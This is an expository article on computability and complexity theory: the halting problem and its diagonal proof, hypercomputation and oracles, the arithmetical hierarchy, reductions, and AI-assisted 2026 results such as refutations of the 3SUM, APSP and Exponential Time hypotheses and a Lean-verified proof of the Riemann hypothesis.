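# Hypercomputation, unsolvable problems and what AI can compute

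## Algorithms, Turing machines and the halting problem

Computability theory is the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies which problems an algorithm can solve given unlimited time and memory. Some problems have fast algorithms, some have only algorithms too slow to be useful, and some have no algorithm. A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that would solve problems of the last kind. Researchers have described several, but nobody has built one.

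The best-known problem that no algorithm can solve is determining whether a given program will ever stop. Suppose a company announces that its AI can do this for any program. To judge the claim, a customer has to know what "any program" includes, what sort of machine the AI is, and whether the proof that no algorithm can solve the problem applies to such machines.

### The problem and the machine

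"Does this program stop?" is a decision problem, meaning an infinite family of yes-or-no questions of one form, called instances. Some instances are easy, such as a program that prints one line and ends, or one that adds 1 to a counter forever. Others are famous mathematical questions. A program that checks the even numbers from 4 upward and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes will stop if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is false. A problem is decidable only if one algorithm answers every instance correctly and always stops. Because the company said "any", its claim covers every instance.

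The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) gives the traditional definition of an algorithm, which it calls an "effective method": a finite list of exact instructions that produces the result in a finite number of steps, that a person could carry out with paper and pencil, and that requires no insight or ingenuity. For example, writing out a truth table is an effective method for checking a formula of propositional logic. The table becomes impractically long with more than a few variables, but the method is still effective because the definition doesn't consider how much time or paper the work takes.

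That description is good enough for recognising an algorithm, but proving that a problem has none requires a more precise definition. Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person computing a number to a machine with a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, which serves as the paper. The machine scans one square at a time. Its state and the symbol on that square together determine what it writes or erases, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters next. For example, a machine that tests whether a row of 1s has even length needs just two working states, "even so far" and "odd so far". It starts in "even so far", switches state at each 1 as it moves right, and writes its answer and halts at the first blank square.

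Most attempts to strengthen the Turing machine have not let it compute anything new, even though it looks too weak to represent all of computing. In *Hypercomputation*, a survey of the field, the philosopher Toby Ord notes that Turing machines with several tapes, or that can follow many branches at once, compute the same functions as the standard machine.

Turing also showed how to write a machine's table of instructions as a single number. For a small machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately forever, the number has 47 digits. Since a number can go on a tape, one machine can take the description of another as its input. Turing designed a universal machine that reads such a description and produces the same output as the machine described. An ordinary computer is universal in this sense, apart from its limited memory, so the choice of programming language or chip makes no difference to which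 problems a program can solve. A program can also be the input to another program, or even to itself, and the proof that halting is undecidable relies on this.

### The program that does the opposite

The halting problem, stated in full, takes a program and an input and asks whether the program ever stops on that input. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the standard argument that no program decides it:

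1. Suppose that some program H does decide it. Given any program p and input x, H always finishes, and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs for ever".
2. Use H as a part in a new program, D. Given a program p, D first runs H to find out whether p stops when its input is p's own code.
3. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops at once.
4. Now run D on its own code. If H outputs "stops" for this case, D loops, so H was wrong. If H outputs "runs for ever", D stops, and H was wrong again.
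5. Every step in building D was ordinary programming, apart from the assumption that H exists. So H does not exist.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument, and a table shows why. Number all the programs, and record what each does when its input is the code of each program in turn. The entries here are invented:

| | on code of 1 | on code of 2 | on code of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1 | **stops** | runs on | stops |
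| Program 2 | stops | **runs on** | runs on |
| Program 3 | runs on | stops | **stops** |
| D | runs on | stops | runs on |

D reverses each entry on the diagonal, so it differs from program 1 in the first column, from program 2 in the second, and so on down the list. D is therefore not on the list. But if H existed, D would be a program and would have to be on the list, so H cannot exist.

The proof assumes only that H is a program, that it always answers, and that it is always right. H could be a theorem prover, a neural network or a billion lines of code that nobody understands. The same proof can therefore be used to test a company's claim that its AI solves the halting problem. Provided that the code and the input fix the AI's answer, anyone with the code can build D around it and ask the AI whether D stops when given D's own code. If the AI answers, it will be wrong. If it never answers,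 D waits for ever, so the correct answer is "runs for ever" and the AI has failed to give it. The company must therefore accept that its AI is sometimes wrong, that it sometimes gives no answer, or that it is not a program and does something no Turing machine can do.

The usual textbook attribution of this proof to Turing's 1936 paper isn't quite right. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in the paper, and that Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the endless digits of a number. Turing proved that it is undecidable whether a machine will print infinitely many digits, and from this, that it is undecidable whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. The question about a single symbol is very nearly the halting problem, because one can alter any program so that it prints a special symbol just before it stops. The self-referential argument appeared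 in Stephen Kleene's 1952 textbook, and the name "halting problem" in Martin Davis's 1958 textbook. Hamkins and Nenu think it fair to say that Turing "essentially proved" the result, which seems reasonable.

### Why a "yes" is easier than a "no"

The halting problem is semi-decidable, which means that an algorithm can confirm every "yes" in finite time but may run forever on a "no". The algorithm runs the program and reports "yes" if it stops. It cannot report "no" while the program is running, because a program still running after a year might stop tomorrow. No algorithm can calculate in advance how long is long enough to wait. If one could, we could run each program for that long, answer "no" if it was still running, and so decide the halting problem.

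A cleverer method could confirm some of the "no" answers. If a machine returns to exactly the same state, with the same tape and the same scanned square, it will repeat the same steps forever, and anyone keeping a record of its steps will notice. Hamkins and Nenu place the whole difficulty in programs that run forever without repeating themselves. Their example is a program that searches for ever larger pairs of twin primes (primes that differ by 2). If the pairs run out, the program is not stuck in a loop in the ordinary sense, because it keeps testing new numbers, and nothing in its behaviour shows when the search became hopeless.

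No method can confirm all the "no" answers. If one could, we could run it alongside the watching method on any program, alternating steps between the two. Since the program either stops or doesn't, one of the two methods would eventually confirm the answer. That would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. More generally, a decision problem is decidable exactly when one algorithm can confirm its "yes" answers and another can confirm its "no" answers.

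The company's AI could still be right about every program that stops, given unlimited time, and about many that never stop, but the proof shows that it cannot be right about all programs.

### Rule-following people and physical devices

The diagonal proof shows only that no Turing machine decides halting. Concluding that no algorithm decides halting also requires the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church. According to this thesis, a Turing machine can calculate whatever a person can calculate by following rules.

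The thesis deliberately mentions a person, because in 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did sums by rote. The philosopher Jack Copeland, in *Accelerating Turing Machines*, describes the Turing machine as an idealised model of such a clerk, one who never runs out of paper and never dies. Turing based his argument for the thesis on what a clerk can do. A clerk can distinguish only so many symbols, take in only so many squares at a glance and pass through only so many relevant states of mind, and a machine with a tape can reproduce all of that. Church's quite different definitions of calculability also support the thesis, because they turned out to pick out the same functions as Turing's. Hardly anyone now doubts the thesis, although Turing did not regard his argument as a mathematical proof. He wrote in 1936 that any argument for it was at bottom an appeal to intuition. A few later logicians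 have argued that a proof is possible.

The physical Church–Turing thesis is the much bolder claim that no physical device can compute anything that a Turing machine cannot. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Robin Gandy was perhaps the first to distinguish it explicitly from the Church–Turing thesis, in 1980. Gandy observed that the physical thesis fails for some machines in a Newtonian world, where rigid rods can have any length and messengers can travel at any speed. He then showed that if a machine's parts have a minimum size and its signals have a maximum speed, then under a few further conditions a Turing machine can calculate whatever it does. Gandy acknowledged that this result applies only to machines that work in discrete steps, not to analogue ones, and later critics have found discrete machines that his conditions do not cover.

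Copeland stresses this distinction. He points out that Church's and Turing's definitions were all attempts to capture what a person can do by rote, so their agreement is not evidence about the limits of machines, though people often cite it as evidence that no machine could do more. Copeland and Proudfoot (2000), in *Introduction to Hypercomputation*, go further and call it a myth that Turing showed stronger machines to be impossible. They are right about the content of the 1936 paper, which contains no theorem about every possible machine.

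A working hypercomputer would therefore refute the physical thesis but leave the Church–Turing thesis and the diagonal proof intact. The Church–Turing thesis concerns what a clerk could compute with pencil and paper, and the hypercomputer's answers would come from a physical process that no clerk could imitate. Ord similarly treats the claim about idealised mathematicians as well supported and the claims about physical processes as questions about how the universe happens to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards the physical question as open. No one has proved the physical thesis or produced a device that violates it, but this does not make the two sides equally plausible.

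Stating the physical thesis requires specifying which states of a device count as its input and which as its output. Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, show that many physical systems can be interpreted as performing infinitely many different computations, depending on how an observer translates their states into symbols. Anyone who claims that a device computes something no Turing machine can therefore has to fix the translation beforehand and keep it simple enough for a Turing machine to carry out, because otherwise the uncomputable step might happen in the translation rather than in the device.

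### Oracles and hypercomputers

Turing himself proposed computing with help from beyond the Turing machine. In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1939), he imagined an oracle, a device that answers every instance of a given problem in one step. In Ord's description, a Turing machine consults the oracle by marking two squares on its tape, with the number of squares between the marks encoding the question, and entering a special "call" state. It then enters one of two further states, which stand for "yes" and "no". With an oracle for the halting problem, such a machine decides halting trivially. It also decides every other semi-decidable problem, by using the oracle to check whether the search for a "yes" would ever end.

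Some problems remain unsolvable even with an oracle. Rewriting the program D for machines that may consult the oracle produces the same contradiction, which shows that none of them can decide which oracle machines halt. For each stronger oracle, there is a harder problem that machines using it cannot solve, so the sequence of harder problems never ends.

Turing did not explain how the oracle works, except to say that it "cannot be a machine". Copeland and Proudfoot treat the oracle as a black box that some physical process might one day fill, and regard Turing as the first to investigate machines of this kind. The biographical article *Alan Turing* rejects that reading because oracle machines are only partly mechanical and Turing used them to explore what mechanical processes cannot do. Turing's remark supports the article's view. A defender of Copeland and Proudfoot could reply that by "machine"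 Turing just meant "Turing machine", which would make the remark true by definition. The dispute is about Turing's intentions and has no bearing on whether a physical oracle could exist.

A hypercomputer is a hypothetical machine that computes some definite function that no Turing machine computes. The word "definite" excludes a device that only tosses a fair coin forever. With probability one, such a device will produce a sequence that no Turing machine can generate, because there are only as many Turing machines as whole numbers and vastly more endless sequences. But nobody could use it to find out anything in particular. The function must also stay the same from one question to the next. Ord points out that if one may choose the oracle after seeing the problem, any problem becomes "solvable", since the oracle can be an infinite table of its answers.

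The Centre for Discrete Mathematics and Theoretical Computer Science's *Hypercomputation* page credits the word "hypercomputation" to Copeland and Proudfoot in 1999, the year it appeared in the subtitle of Scientific American's *Alan Turing's Forgotten Ideas in Computer Science*. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Martin Davis, whose textbook had named the halting problem, complained that its promoters had ignored decades of work on non-computability and replaced "non" with "hyper". His complaint is fair about the mathematics, which logicians had already worked out in terms of oracles. But the newer literature adds proposals for physical machines, some of which would complete infinitely many steps in a finite time, while others would use infinitely precise quantities.

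### Real computers have finite memory

One objection is that real computers, unlike Turing machines, have limited memory. A computer with n bits of memory, cut off from the outside world, has at most 2ⁿ configurations. After 2ⁿ steps it has either stopped or returned to an earlier configuration, in which case it will repeat itself forever. The halting problem is therefore decidable for any one real computer, by running the program for 2ⁿ steps and checking whether it has stopped.

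The objection is correct but has almost no practical use. One gigabyte of memory is 8 billion bits, so it has 2 to the power of 8 billion possible states, a number with about 2.4 billion digits. No one will ever run a program for that many steps. The method also needs more memory than the computer being tested, because the checker has to store that computer's entire contents and a count of the steps.

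Unlike the finite picture, the Turing machine reflects the fact that programmers rarely write a program for a fixed amount of memory. The same multiplication code runs on small and large computers, and handles longer numbers on the large ones. Ord notes that people usually think of the tape as finite but unbounded, with blank squares added when the machine reaches the end. Any computation that stops will have used only a finite stretch of it. Turing took the same view of real hardware. In a 1945 design for an electronic computer, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he described the problems it could solve as a subset of those a clerk could solve by fixed rules, and measured the subset by how much paper and time the clerk would have.

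The idealisation therefore makes the computer more capable than it really is. A real machine may well run out of memory or time on a task that a Turing machine can complete. But if no Turing machine can decide halting for all programs, neither can an ordinary program on a computer with less memory. The company could make a narrower claim, that its AI can tell whether any program will stop on a computer with one gigabyte of memory. No theorem about undecidability rules that out, but the company would still have to explain how the AI avoids the 2ⁿ steps.

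## Placing a problem on the scale from tractable to unsolvable

A decidable problem can still be infeasible in practice, as the 2ⁿ steps for the one-gigabyte computer show. Complexity theory, the study of the resources algorithms use, ranks decidable problems by how fast the number of steps grows with the input size n. Computability theory ranks undecidable problems by how strong an oracle they require. Placed end to end, the two rankings form a single scale. Judging a claim that a machine can solve a problem starts with locating the problem on that scale.

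### From shortest paths to halting

Finding the shortest route between every pair of towns on a map is at the tractable end of the scale. The textbook method allows one more town at a time as a stopover. For each new town k and each pair of towns i and j, it checks whether going from i to k and then to j is shorter than the best route found so far. With n towns, this takes about n³ steps. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and P is the class of decision (yes-or-no) problems that have such an algorithm. The decision version of the map problem asks whether the route between two towns is shorter than a given length. For 100 towns, the method takes about a million steps. A machine doing 10¹⁸ steps a second, about the speed of the largest supercomputers, would finish in a trillionth of a second.

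Satisfiability is the problem of deciding whether some way of setting the variables of a logical formula to true or false makes the formula true. Checking a proposed setting is quick, so satisfiability belongs to NP, the class of decision problems in which every "yes" answer has a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Finding the evidence may be much harder. The obvious method tries all 2ⁿ settings of n variables, and for n = 100 a machine that tries 10¹⁸ settings per second would need about 40,000 years. A machine twice as fast could handle only one more variable in the same time. These figures describe the worst case for the crudest method. Programs called SAT solvers settle many formulas with thousands of variables, because formulas from engineering often have a structure that lets the solver skip most settings. But nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm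 that works for every formula.

Generalised chess is the problem of deciding whether a player can force a win from a given position on an n×n board. An algorithm could list every position, mark the checkmates, and work backward to find the positions from which a player can force a win. Since each square is empty or holds one of twelve pieces, there are up to 13 to the power n² arrangements, or about 10⁷¹ on an ordinary board. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that every algorithm for the problem takes exponential time, provided that no rule limits the length of a game. There is no obvious short proof that a player can force a win, because a winning strategy needs a reply to everything the opponent might do.

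Presburger arithmetic is harder still. It consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, such as "every number is the sum of two equal numbers, or one more than such a sum". In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger found an algorithm that decides whether any such statement is true. In 1974 Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved that every such algorithm needs at least 2 to the power 2ᶜⁿ steps on some statements of length n, where c is a fixed positive number. When cn is 10, that is 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, a number with 309 digits. Our machine would need about 10²⁹⁰ seconds, and the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

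However long these algorithms take, we can calculate in advance a number of steps within which each will finish. This is impossible for the halting problem, because whatever method a program uses to calculate a time limit for each program, some program halts after its limit. A machine a trillion times faster could confirm that more programs halt, but no amount of time is enough to settle every case.

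### A reduction worked in full

Researchers usually place a problem on the scale by comparing it with one whose place they already know. The comparison uses a reduction, a computable translation that preserves the answers.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives an example of a hard search in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog he writes with Bill Gasarch. Someone at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another, a group that mathematicians call a clique. Nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Satisfiability reduces to this problem, as a small formula shows:

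(a or b) and (not-a or b) and (not-b or c)

The formula is true when each bracket contains at least one true term. To translate it into a question about friends:

1. Create one user for each term in each bracket. This formula gives six users.
2. Make two users friends if they come from different brackets and do not contradict each other, as a and not-a do.
3. Ask whether the network has a clique with as many users as there are brackets, which here is three.

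If some setting makes the formula true, each bracket contains at least one true term, and we can choose the user for one such term from each bracket. These users are all friends, because they come from different brackets and two true terms never contradict each other. Conversely, if the network has a clique of three, it contains one user from each bracket, because users from the same bracket are never friends. No two of their terms contradict each other, so we can make all the terms true at once, which makes every bracket true. In this example, the two users for b and the one for c form a clique, and making b and c true satisfies the formula whatever a is.

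The translation is fast because it only has to compare every pair of terms. A fast algorithm for finding cliques would therefore give a fast algorithm for satisfiability, so finding cliques is at least as hard as satisfiability. Showing that a task can be written as a hard problem doesn't prove that the task is hard, because easy problems can also be translated into satisfiability. A proof by reduction has to translate the hard problem into the task.

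In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently proved that every problem in NP reduces to satisfiability. They wrote out the checking algorithm's computation, step by step, as one large formula. Problems in NP with this property are called NP-complete, and either all of them have fast algorithms or none does. Computational Complexity notes that there are tens of thousands of them, including the clique problem and the travelling salesman's search for the shortest tour.

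### Above the halting problem

Reductions work the same way among undecidable problems, except that the translation may take any finite amount of time. For example, the halting problem reduces to the question "does this program halt on every input?", which matters to anyone who wants software that never hangs. Given a program p and an input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input and runs p on x. The new program halts on every input exactly when p halts on x, so this question is at least as hard as the halting problem.

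Deciding whether a program halts on every input is harder than the halting problem, which concerns a single input. If a program halts on a given input, the completed run is finite evidence. But that run covers only one of infinitely many inputs, and showing that a program fails to halt on some input requires proving that the run never ends. For example, suppose a program takes a number n and searches for a pair of twin primes larger than n, halting when it finds one. It halts on every input exactly when there are infinitely many twin primes, which no finite number of runs could establish.

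The arithmetical hierarchy measures this difference by counting quantifiers, the phrases "there exists" and "for all". Let R be a relation between numbers that an algorithm can check. The levels are:

- Σ₁: "there exists y such that R(x, y)"
- Π₁: "for all y, R(x, y)"
- Σ₂: "there exists y such that for all z, R(x, y, z)"
- Π₂: "for all y there exists z such that R(x, y, z)"

Σₙ and Πₙ continue the pattern with n alternating quantifiers. Two "there exists" quantifiers in a row can be merged into one, because a single number can encode a pair, so only alternations raise the level. The problems in both Σ₁ and Π₁ are exactly the decidable ones.

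The halting problem belongs to Σ₁ because a program halts if there exists a number t such that it halts within t steps, and an algorithm can check this for any given t. Whether a program never halts is a Π₁ problem. Whether it halts on every input is a Π₂ problem, because such a t must exist for every input. NP resembles a small version of Σ₁ in that the answer is yes when evidence exists, but in NP the evidence must also be short and fast to check.

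The last example is the truth of arithmetic, the problem of deciding whether any given statement about whole numbers that may use both addition and multiplication is true. Adding multiplication to Presburger's language turns a decidable problem into one that lies above every finite level of the hierarchy. Ord explains that the language of arithmetic can express every problem in the hierarchy and no others, so a machine that decided arithmetical truth would decide the problems at every level. If arithmetical truth belonged to some level n, all the problems of level n + 1 would reduce to it and would belong to level n too. That is impossible, because each level contains problems that the levels below it do not.

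### Why every oracle leaves something unsolved

An oracle for the halting problem removes one quantifier from the question of whether a program p halts on every input. A machine with this oracle can go through the inputs one by one, checking whether p halts on each. If p runs forever on some input, the machine will find it and report "no". If p halts on every input, the machine will keep checking forever. The oracle therefore lets the machine confirm every "no", but still not every "yes".

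No program that uses the halting oracle can decide whether any given ordinary program halts on every input. Suppose one could, and call it M. An ordinary computer could then imitate M by making a series of guesses. At stage s, it runs M for s steps. Whenever M consults the oracle about a program, the computer runs that program for s steps and takes the answer to be "halts" if it finishes and "never halts" if it doesn't. If M finishes within its s steps, the computer guesses M's output. Otherwise it guesses "yes". Early guesses may be wrong, but M consults the oracle only finitely many times before it finishes, so the guesses eventually settle on M's answer.

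We can now write an ordinary program q that applies this guessing to its own code. On input n, q goes through stages n, n + 1, n + 2 and so on, and halts at the first stage where the guess about q is "no, it does not halt on every input". If q halts on every input, "no" guesses occur at infinitely many stages, so M's real answer must be "no". If q runs forever on some input n, every guess from stage n on is "yes", so M's real answer must be "yes". M is wrong in both cases, so it does not exist.

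Deciding the question takes a stronger oracle, one that solves the halting problem for machines that already have a halting oracle. Logicians call the step from an oracle to the halting problem for machines that use it a jump. Ord gives the general rule that a machine with an oracle reached after n jumps can decide exactly the problems that are in both Σₙ₊₁ and Πₙ₊₁. An oracle that combined all the finite jumps would decide the truth of every statement of arithmetic.

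The jump always produces a problem that the original oracle cannot solve, because no oracle machine can decide the halting problem for machines with the same oracle. Suppose that, for some oracle O, a program H with access to O could correctly decide whether any program with access to O halts on a given input. We could then build the contrary program D from H, as in the ordinary halting proof. D consults O only through H, so H must correctly decide whether D halts, and running D on its own code produces the same contradiction.

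This proof works whatever answers O gives, so it applies to the halting oracle, the oracle for arithmetical truth and anything stronger. It does not make a halting oracle contradictory, because that oracle only has to decide whether ordinary programs halt, and a D built around it is not an ordinary program.

Counting leads to the same conclusion for hypercomputers whose answers cannot feed into a further computation. If each program for the machine is a finite text, decision problems vastly outnumber programs, just as infinite sequences outnumber Turing machines, so almost all decision problems have no program on that machine. Therefore, no device could solve every problem, whatever the laws of physics are.

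### Which borders are theorems

The examples, in order:

| Problem | Place on the scale | What mathematicians have proved |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | P | A polynomial-time algorithm exists |
| Satisfiability | NP-complete | As hard as anything in NP; whether it is outside P is open |
| Generalised chess | Exponential time | Outside P |
| Presburger arithmetic | At least doubly exponential time | Harder than generalised chess |
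| Halting | Σ₁ | Undecidable |
| Halting on every input | Π₂ | Undecidable even with a halting oracle |
| Truth of arithmetic | Above every finite level | Undecidable with any finite number of jumps |

Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published a theorem in 1965 which implies that some problems solvable in exponential time can't be solved in polynomial time. The proof adds a time limit to the halting argument. Given the code of a program p, another program runs p on that code for up to 2ⁿ steps, where n is the code's length, and then gives the opposite answer. This takes exponential time, but it always finishes, and it computes something that no program with a much smaller time limit can. Generalised chess is as hard as any problem in exponential time, so it has no polynomial-time algorithm. NP lies between P and exponential time, so it must differ from at least one of them, but nobody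 has proved that it differs from P.

The same trick cannot settle P versus NP on its own. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls that some oracles make P equal to NP and others make them different. An oracle for generalised chess makes them equal, because it already lets polynomial-time machines solve every problem solvable in exponential time. The halting proof works unchanged for every oracle, but a proof that P differs from NP must fail for the oracles that make them equal, so it needs an idea that the halting proof lacks.

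AI has recently proved statements close to this border. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies many optimisation problems are NP-hard even to approximate slightly better than a standard method does. "NP-hard" means at least as hard as everything in NP, so these approximations are intractable only if P differs from NP.

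On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs that VP differs from VNP. The question of whether they differ is an algebraic counterpart of P versus NP, and it concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Small circuits of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant, and the proofs show that no small circuit can compute the permanent. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that both proofs end with a diagonal argument after a difficult compression step.

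P versus NP itself was still open in early December 2026. Aaronson had put the probability that P differs from NP at 97%, lowered it to 95% after an AI result on satisfiability that October, and raised it to 96% after the VP result. He thinks a proof could come at any time, while Fortnow advises readers not to expect AI to settle the question soon. Both have little evidence for their forecasts, because a proof needs an idea that nobody has had yet.

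### The barriers that fell in October 2026

The satisfiability result was one of several that month in which AI refuted a conjecture about hardness. Two others concerned problems already known to be in P, 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. A textbook algorithm solves it in about n² steps by sorting the numbers and then, for each one, searching inward from both ends of the list for two others that cancel it. Decades of work had sped up this method, and the n³ method for shortest paths, only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Researchers therefore hypothesized that no algorithm for 3SUM has an exponent below 2 and that none for all-pairs shortest paths has an exponent below 3. They then used reductions to show that a substantially faster algorithm for any of many other problems would refute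 one of these hypotheses.

Both hypotheses are false. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP via Triangles in Sparse Lopsided Graphs* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) solves 3SUM in about n^1.9992 steps and all-pairs shortest paths in about n^2.9995, for whole numbers of reasonable size. Anthropic's model Claude discovered the algorithm, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. Claude also checked the main results in Lean, a program that verifies proofs.

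Earlier researchers had reduced both problems to finding which pairs of points in a network, out of a given list, have a neighbour in common. Multiplying two tables of numbers answers this for every possible pair, but just writing down all those answers takes too long. The new algorithm starts from Don Coppersmith's 1982 multiplication method, which splits the task into smaller and smaller pieces. The algorithm skips every piece that contributes only to pairs not on the list, though it was difficult to show that this skips enough of them.

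The reductions had served as evidence that the network question was hard. But a reduction from A to B also gives a fast algorithm for A once somebody solves B quickly, so the same reductions gave faster algorithms for 3SUM, shortest paths and dozens of related problems. 3SUM itself reduces to the problem of finding three points on a line among n points in the plane, but no reduction goes the other way. The faster 3SUM algorithm therefore removed the evidence that this problem could not be solved faster, but did not provide a faster way to solve it.

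In practice almost nothing changes. For a million numbers, n^1.9992 is about 1% smaller than n², and it is half of n² only when n is around 10³⁷⁶. This comparison ignores constant factors in the running time, which Alman and Vassilevska Williams call "enormous". Smaller exponents may follow. *A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP*, by other researchers, appeared the same month.

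Later in October, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast satisfiability can be solved, was refuted. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi put the hypothesis forward in 1999. It held that for some constant c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT, the version of satisfiability in which each bracket has at most three terms, takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation. According to Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the paper's core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. The o(n) in the title stands for an exponent that grows more slowly than n. By 28 November there was a simpler refutation, which Cook (2026) describes in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

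Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives the exponent for OpenAI's 3-SAT algorithm as roughly n log log n / √(log n), times an unspecified constant. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the exponent for 100 variables is about 106, which is worse than trying every setting. The algorithm is faster only above 65,536 variables, where both methods would take far too long. It is also far from polynomial, so it leaves P versus NP open. It doesn't speed up the travelling salesman problem either, because translating that problem into 3-SAT creates too many variables. If n cities became n² variables, for instance, an exponent slightly below n² would still be far above n.

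### Why a proved border is different

The evidence for the refuted hypotheses had looked respectable. Gasarch wrote down the reasons for believing them about two years before the refutations, and published the note afterwards as *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). Many people had tried and failed to find a faster algorithm for 3SUM, which he said was "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting. He thought the case for P ≠ NP was stronger, because a fast algorithm for satisfiability would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. There was no such theorem for 3SUM, only 15 to 20 equivalent problems.

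There were other signs that 3SUM might have a faster algorithm than conjectured. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that fast methods for it already existed in some more powerful models of computation. No such methods were known for general satisfiability, and they suggested that refuting the hypotheses about it might require other techniques. Those hypotheses were refuted within weeks. Experts can tell better-supported conjectures from weaker ones, but in October 2026 the better-supported ones lasted only slightly longer. P ≠ NP has more support than any of them, but that support also consists of failed attempts to refute it and how surprising P = NP would be.

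An unproved barrier of this kind means that people have searched for an algorithm and not found one. AI can search faster, combine more techniques and persist with approaches that people abandoned, so it may find one they missed. The halting theorem, by contrast, shows that no algorithm for the halting problem exists, because the diagonal proof gives, for any proposed program, an input on which it fails. Greater intelligence can't find such an algorithm, just as it can't find an even prime larger than 2.

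But a proof rules out only methods that fit its assumptions. Long before 2026, researchers had proved that algorithms that only add and compare path lengths need about n³ steps to find shortest paths. That theorem still holds, but the new algorithm gets below n³ because it also multiplies numbers, which the theorem's model does not allow. Getting around the halting theorem in the same way would require an operation that no Turing machine can perform, because the theorem already covers every operation a program can carry out.

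## One case or every case: what a claimed solution has solved

The halting theorem doesn't rule out a correct answer to any particular instance of the halting problem, or to a million of them. So when a company reports that its AI has solved an undecidable problem, a customer needs to know whether the AI has answered some instances or has a method that answers all of them.

### Why every single instance is decidable

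Nobody knows whether the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture ever stops, but an algorithm that correctly answers this question exists. It is either the program that prints "yes" or the program that prints "no". A problem is decidable if a correct algorithm exists, even if nobody knows which algorithm that is.

The same goes for any finite set of instances. A thousand programs have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible tables of yes-or-no answers. Exactly one is correct, and a program that looks up answers in that table decides all thousand instances. It is hard to find out which table is correct because no general method can confirm every "no".

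An AI can answer infinitely many cases of the halting problem correctly without solving it. A program that has no loops and never calls itself always stops. There are infinitely many such programs, and an AI could correctly answer "stops" for all of them without being able to answer for any others.

Any AI that is a program must fail on infinitely many instances of the halting problem, by giving either a wrong answer or none. If it failed on only a thousand, we could put the correct answers to those in a table and have the AI check the table first. The combination would decide the halting problem, which is impossible. So even if the company fixed every failure its customers reported, infinitely many would remain.

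### The Riemann hypothesis as a halting question

One famous instance, the Riemann hypothesis, was settled in November 2026. Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859 that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the "trivial" zeros at −2, −4, −6 and so on, is a complex number whose real part is exactly 1/2. The zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

A search for a counterexample doesn't have to involve complex numbers. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias published an equivalent statement about whole numbers and their divisors. Write Hₙ for the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n, the divisors of n add up to at most

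Hₙ + e^(Hₙ) × ln(Hₙ)

For n = 12 the divisors add up to 28, and the limit is about 28.32. A program can check one n after another and stop if it ever finds a sum above the limit. That program stops if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false.

In 2016 Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built an explicit Turing machine that halts if and only if the Riemann hypothesis is false. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) cites a version with 744 states, and a machine for Goldbach's conjecture with only 25. The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the 744-state machine, started on a blank tape, never halts. Running the machine could refute this claim but could never confirm it.

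The confirmation came as a proof. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who had worked with Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written for the proof checker Lean. It is 17 million lines long. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had already vetted its statement of the hypothesis. The communities established three further things:

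- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved is exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several separately written checkers had accepted the proof.

Someone can still cheat in a formal proof by adding the desired conclusion, or something close to it, as an axiom. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that this proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. Sutherland's fastest check of the whole exported proof took 3 minutes and 15 seconds on 64 processor threads. Nobody has to understand the proof's 17 million lines to be sure of the result, although mathematicians still have to work out and explain the ideas behind it.

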